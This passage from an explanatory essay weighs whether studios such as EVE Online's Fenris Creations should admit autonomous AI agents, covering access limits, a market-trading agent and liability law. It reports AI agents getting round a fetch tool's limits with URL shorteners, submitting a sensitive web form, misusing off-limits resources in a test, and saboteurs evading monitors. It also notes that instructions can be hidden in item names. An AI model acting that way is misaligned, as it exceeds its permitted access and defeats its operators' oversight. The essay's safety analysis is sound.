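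The studio's finances matter too, because it needs people to watch the agents and deal with complaints. Pétursson said the company is profitable and has strong reserves, according to TweakTown's *Eve Online dev CCP Games changes name to Fenris Creations*. Pearl Abyss, however, cited "persistent operating losses" when it sold the studio. In November 2026 Fenris cut jobs on the EVE Frontier team, according to Popko's *Fenris Creations confirms layoffs on EVE Frontier team*. It has also cut staff in Reykjavík and proposed redundancies in London, though it told PocketGamer.biz that development of all three games would continue (*Fenris Creations cuts Reykjavík team and proposes London layoffs*).

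Little evidence exists of what players think. The blogger wilhelm2451 (2026), in *EVE Online Layoffs as CCP/Fenris Reverts to it Pre-Acquisition Problems*, had worried since the buyback that the old management would return to a cycle of enthusiasm for new ideas followed by layoffs. His complaint is about management, not AI. An Engadget journalist asked what players would get from the partnership besides "having their actions tracked and catalogued by researchers". One blogger and one journalist can't represent the game's players. Moufarek and Bolton don't describe any way for players to influence the decision.

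### Matching the limits to the links

| Link | Worst plausible effect | Can anyone undo it? | Measures that limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host computer | A stranger runs programs with the owner's permissions | Deleted files, if there is a backup; stolen passwords can only be replaced | A container with read-only files, a separate user account, a stop switch |
| Internet tools | The agent breaks into an outsider's system | Rarely in full | A short list of permitted sites, human approval before it submits anything, logs |
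| Physical control | A machine injures somebody | No | Read-only data where possible, limits inside the controller, a wired emergency stop |
| Identity | An adult or a program gains a child's trust under a false identity | No | Separate, labelled accounts for agents, no access to players' records |
| Money | The agent empties a wallet or disrupts a market | Often in a closed game, rarely on a blockchain | A separate wallet, a spending cap, delays and human approval for large payments |

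Most of these measures follow least privilege, an old rule of security engineering that each program should get only the access its job requires. They are well established for ordinary software, but the evidence that they work for AI agents is uneven.

Read-only access is the strongest measure for an agent that only needs to look, since a system that accepts no commands can't carry out a bad one. But it is easy to get wrong on the web. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using URL-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching pages. In another case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the effects were minimal, although some of the cases involved US government websites. Operators also have to check that limits are in place, because test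 environments have been connected to the internet by accident.

Instructions can't replace such limits. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports the results of Siren, a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the barriers around its agents. Claude Mythos 5 misused off-limits resources in 25.8% of scenarios, and Anthropic's newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. This is a large improvement, but a studio running thousands of sessions would still need the barriers.

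Separate accounts limit what an intruder can reach with one stolen password. No experiment seems to have measured how much they reduce harm from agents in games, so the case for them rests on experience with other software.

The best evidence for caps comes from Ronin, whose operators responded to the 2022 theft by limiting how much money could leave its bridge at once. In August 2024, a faulty update let outsiders make withdrawals without proper approval. They took about $12 million, the most the limit allowed, and the operators paused the bridge about 40 minutes after the first sign of trouble. The outsiders later returned the money.

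A spending cap limits how much an agent can lose by buying but not by selling, so an agent that sells also needs a minimum price. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, each participating employee's agent had $100 to spend on other employees' belongings, such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The $100 cap would not have stopped an agent from selling its owner's snowboard for a dollar.

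Delays help only if someone uses the time to intervene. Six days passed between the 2022 Ronin theft and its disclosure, so a one-day hold on large withdrawals would probably not have saved the money unless it also triggered an alert. There is no direct evidence on how well delays limit harm from AI agents.

Anthropic used human approval in its office shop. In the first phase, people reviewed the agent's emails before they went out, according to Willison, in *Project Vend*. In the second phase, Anthropic gave the agent a web browser but no way to pay, so that it would have to check with a person before buying anything. The shop's better results in that phase can't be credited to the approvals, because the model and several of its tools had also changed. Constant requests tire people, so approval works best for a few large or unusual actions.

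Logs help people find and repair harm afterwards, but they can take a long time to search. When Anthropic looked for further break-ins, a first scan left 9.2 million records for Claude to review, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A log must also record the right things. In Project EVE, separate models that could read the team's messages but not see what each agent did caught 30% to 40% of the saboteurs.

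A stop switch works only if someone notices the problem in time. Ronin's operators and the UK's AI Security Institute both stopped unwanted activity within about an hour, but in one of the Claude incidents, a software fault kept the agent running after it had tried to end the task. Operators should therefore test the switch before the agent starts and make sure it works without the agent's cooperation.

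### An agent on the players' market

Suppose a studio wants an agent to trade on its players' market, so that newcomers can always find a buyer for their ore. The agent only needs to see prices and place orders, so the studio should deny it access to the web, the chat, and players' names and payment records. That removes the internet and identity links. The agent should run on a separate machine that holds no other studio data. It should receive item numbers instead of item names, because a stranger could hide instructions in a name.

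The agent should send its orders to a small program that checks them before they reach the game. The program could reject any order priced more than 10% above or below the previous day's average, and any order that would raise the agent's share of a day's trade in an item above 5%. These figures are examples, but the program must enforce its limits whatever the agent decides. Staff would approve the largest orders and could freeze the agent's account, which would also cancel its open orders.

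If the account holds 3 billion ISK and can't borrow or draw on other funds, the studio can't lose more than that. Players are less well protected because a trader's profit in a live market comes from them, though some get a quicker sale in return. A 43% return on 3 billion ISK would take 1.29 billion from players in two weeks. The studio could avoid enriching itself by destroying the profit or by setting the agent's margin close to zero.

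The studio could first test the agent on old orders, as Anthropic did, but recorded orders can't react to the agent. If the agent repeated its 43% return every two weeks for six months, its 3 billion ISK would grow to more than 300 billion. Real competitors would undercut it long before then. A replay therefore tests the program's limits well but predicts the agent's effect on the market poorly. The studio could next let the agent trade a few cheap items for a month, then compare their prices with those of similar items it did not trade.

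When a game's currency and goods stay inside it, the studio can use its logs to cancel trades and restore what players lost, though honest traders lose something too. It often can't do this once players have sold the goods for cash or moved them to a blockchain wallet.

Players would also need to know that the agent has no secret advantage. EVE Online's players have reason to worry about this, because in 2007 a developer at its studio admitted that he had improperly obtained valuable blueprints in the game. The game has since gained an elected players' council. A studio could give such a council the agent's trading records and the right to have the agent switched off.

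### Who pays for a loss?

After Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models, a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) asked who is "ultimately responsible" when an autonomous agent causes harm. Courts apply the ordinary rules on contracts, negligence and defective products to the people and companies behind the agent, and the law generally does not treat the agent itself as responsible.

Contracts leave players with much of the loss. Game licences commonly supply the game "as is", let players use items without owning them, and limit what the studio must pay. Model developers have similar terms. OpenAI's US consumer terms, for example, have capped its liability at the greater of $100 or a year's fees.

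Suppose a friend lends Maria's agent a sword that sells for $200, and a stranger tricks the agent into giving it away. The friend could claim against the stranger, if she can find him, or against Maria for entrusting the sword to an unreliable agent. The studio would cite its licence to deny liability. The model's developer has no contract with the friend and would argue that Maria chose to use its model on a public server. Few people would go to court to pursue any of these claims for $200.

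A studio's licence does not always decide whether an item counts as property. In 2012 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld the conviction of a youth who had helped force a boy to hand over an amulet and a mask in the online game RuneScape. The court held that virtual items could be stolen, although the defence argued that they belonged to the game's maker. This was a criminal case about violence, and it did not settle what a studio or an agent's owner would owe.

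No court or tribunal seems to have ruled on a loss that an autonomous AI agent caused through a game, but there is a similar case about a website chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but a studio whose AI shopkeeper misstated the refund rules would have trouble making the same argument.

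*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's highest court, is closer to the case of the market agent. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange caused customers' accounts to buy from a trading company's program at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades the next day. The court held that the reversal breached the exchange's contract, because the terms made completed trades irreversible. The majority considered what the programmer knew when writing the program to decide whether the trading company had knowingly exploited a mistake. This test is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody writes its trading decisions in advance. Before an agent starts trading, a studio should reserve the right to reverse its trades.

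Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The person who suffered the loss still has to prove the rest of the case.

In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person can claim from the manufacturer of a defective system without proving carelessness. A studio that builds an AI character into its game would generally be the manufacturer, and the company that supplied the model could be liable for a defective component. If both are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect if the claimant shows that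 it was likely. A company can't exclude this liability in its terms.

However, the directive covers only some losses: death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. If a defective agent deleted Maria's photographs and she had no backup, she could probably claim. If it emptied her wallet, she probably could not claim under the directive, which doesn't cover purely financial loss. It is unclear whether a lost sword would count as destroyed data or as financial loss. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a business, so the volunteers behind many game tools would not be liable under it.

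The European Commission proposed separate rules to make it easier to sue over carelessness involving AI, but withdrew them in 2025, so such claims still depend mainly on national law. Many will be hard to prove because an owner, a studio and a model developer can each blame the others. The logs that help a studio repair a market would also show a court whether the agent made a mistake, followed its owner's instructions or was tricked by a stranger.

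### Should live worlds admit autonomous agents?

Pétursson sees EVE as a place to learn how people and AI can coexist "before we have to contend with the same questions in real life". Moufarek and Bolton add that agents could become companions that understand the game, or characters that adapt to what players do. They also want agents to test each update for faults, but a studio can do that on a private copy of the game.

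The main argument against admitting agents is that players built these worlds' economies and alliances for one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that institutions designed for people rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough, and that some could become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper. A game's market could be among the first. An agent that watches prices all night will undercut a player who has to sleep. Customers in a real market might welcome the lower prices, but trading is part of what people came to the game to do, so an agent that does it better can leave them with less to enjoy.

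Bots already play in live worlds despite the rules against them, and supporters can argue that studios could at least label and limit the agents they admit. This argument supports better labelling more than open admission. Studios have not allowed other kinds of cheating just because some players get away with it, and admitting approved agents could make it harder to enforce the ban on the rest, especially on agents that use the ordinary screen and keyboard.

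The case for using games to learn to coexist with agents is stronger, although games can teach only part of this. Players who dislike sharing a game with agents can leave, but workers and shopkeepers often can't leave an economy full of them. A game could still show whether people can recognise agents, whether they trust them too readily, and whether staff can keep up with complaints.

Much of the disagreement is about consent. People who joined EVE Online years ago chose a world run by other people, and labels would let them identify the agents but not choose whether to play alongside them. A separate server for people who want to play with agents would give them that choice. Its volunteers would probably be more enthusiastic about AI than other players, which would bias the results in the agents' favor. That is a drawback for the researchers, but a separate server seems fairer than placing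 agents among people who never agreed to the experiment.
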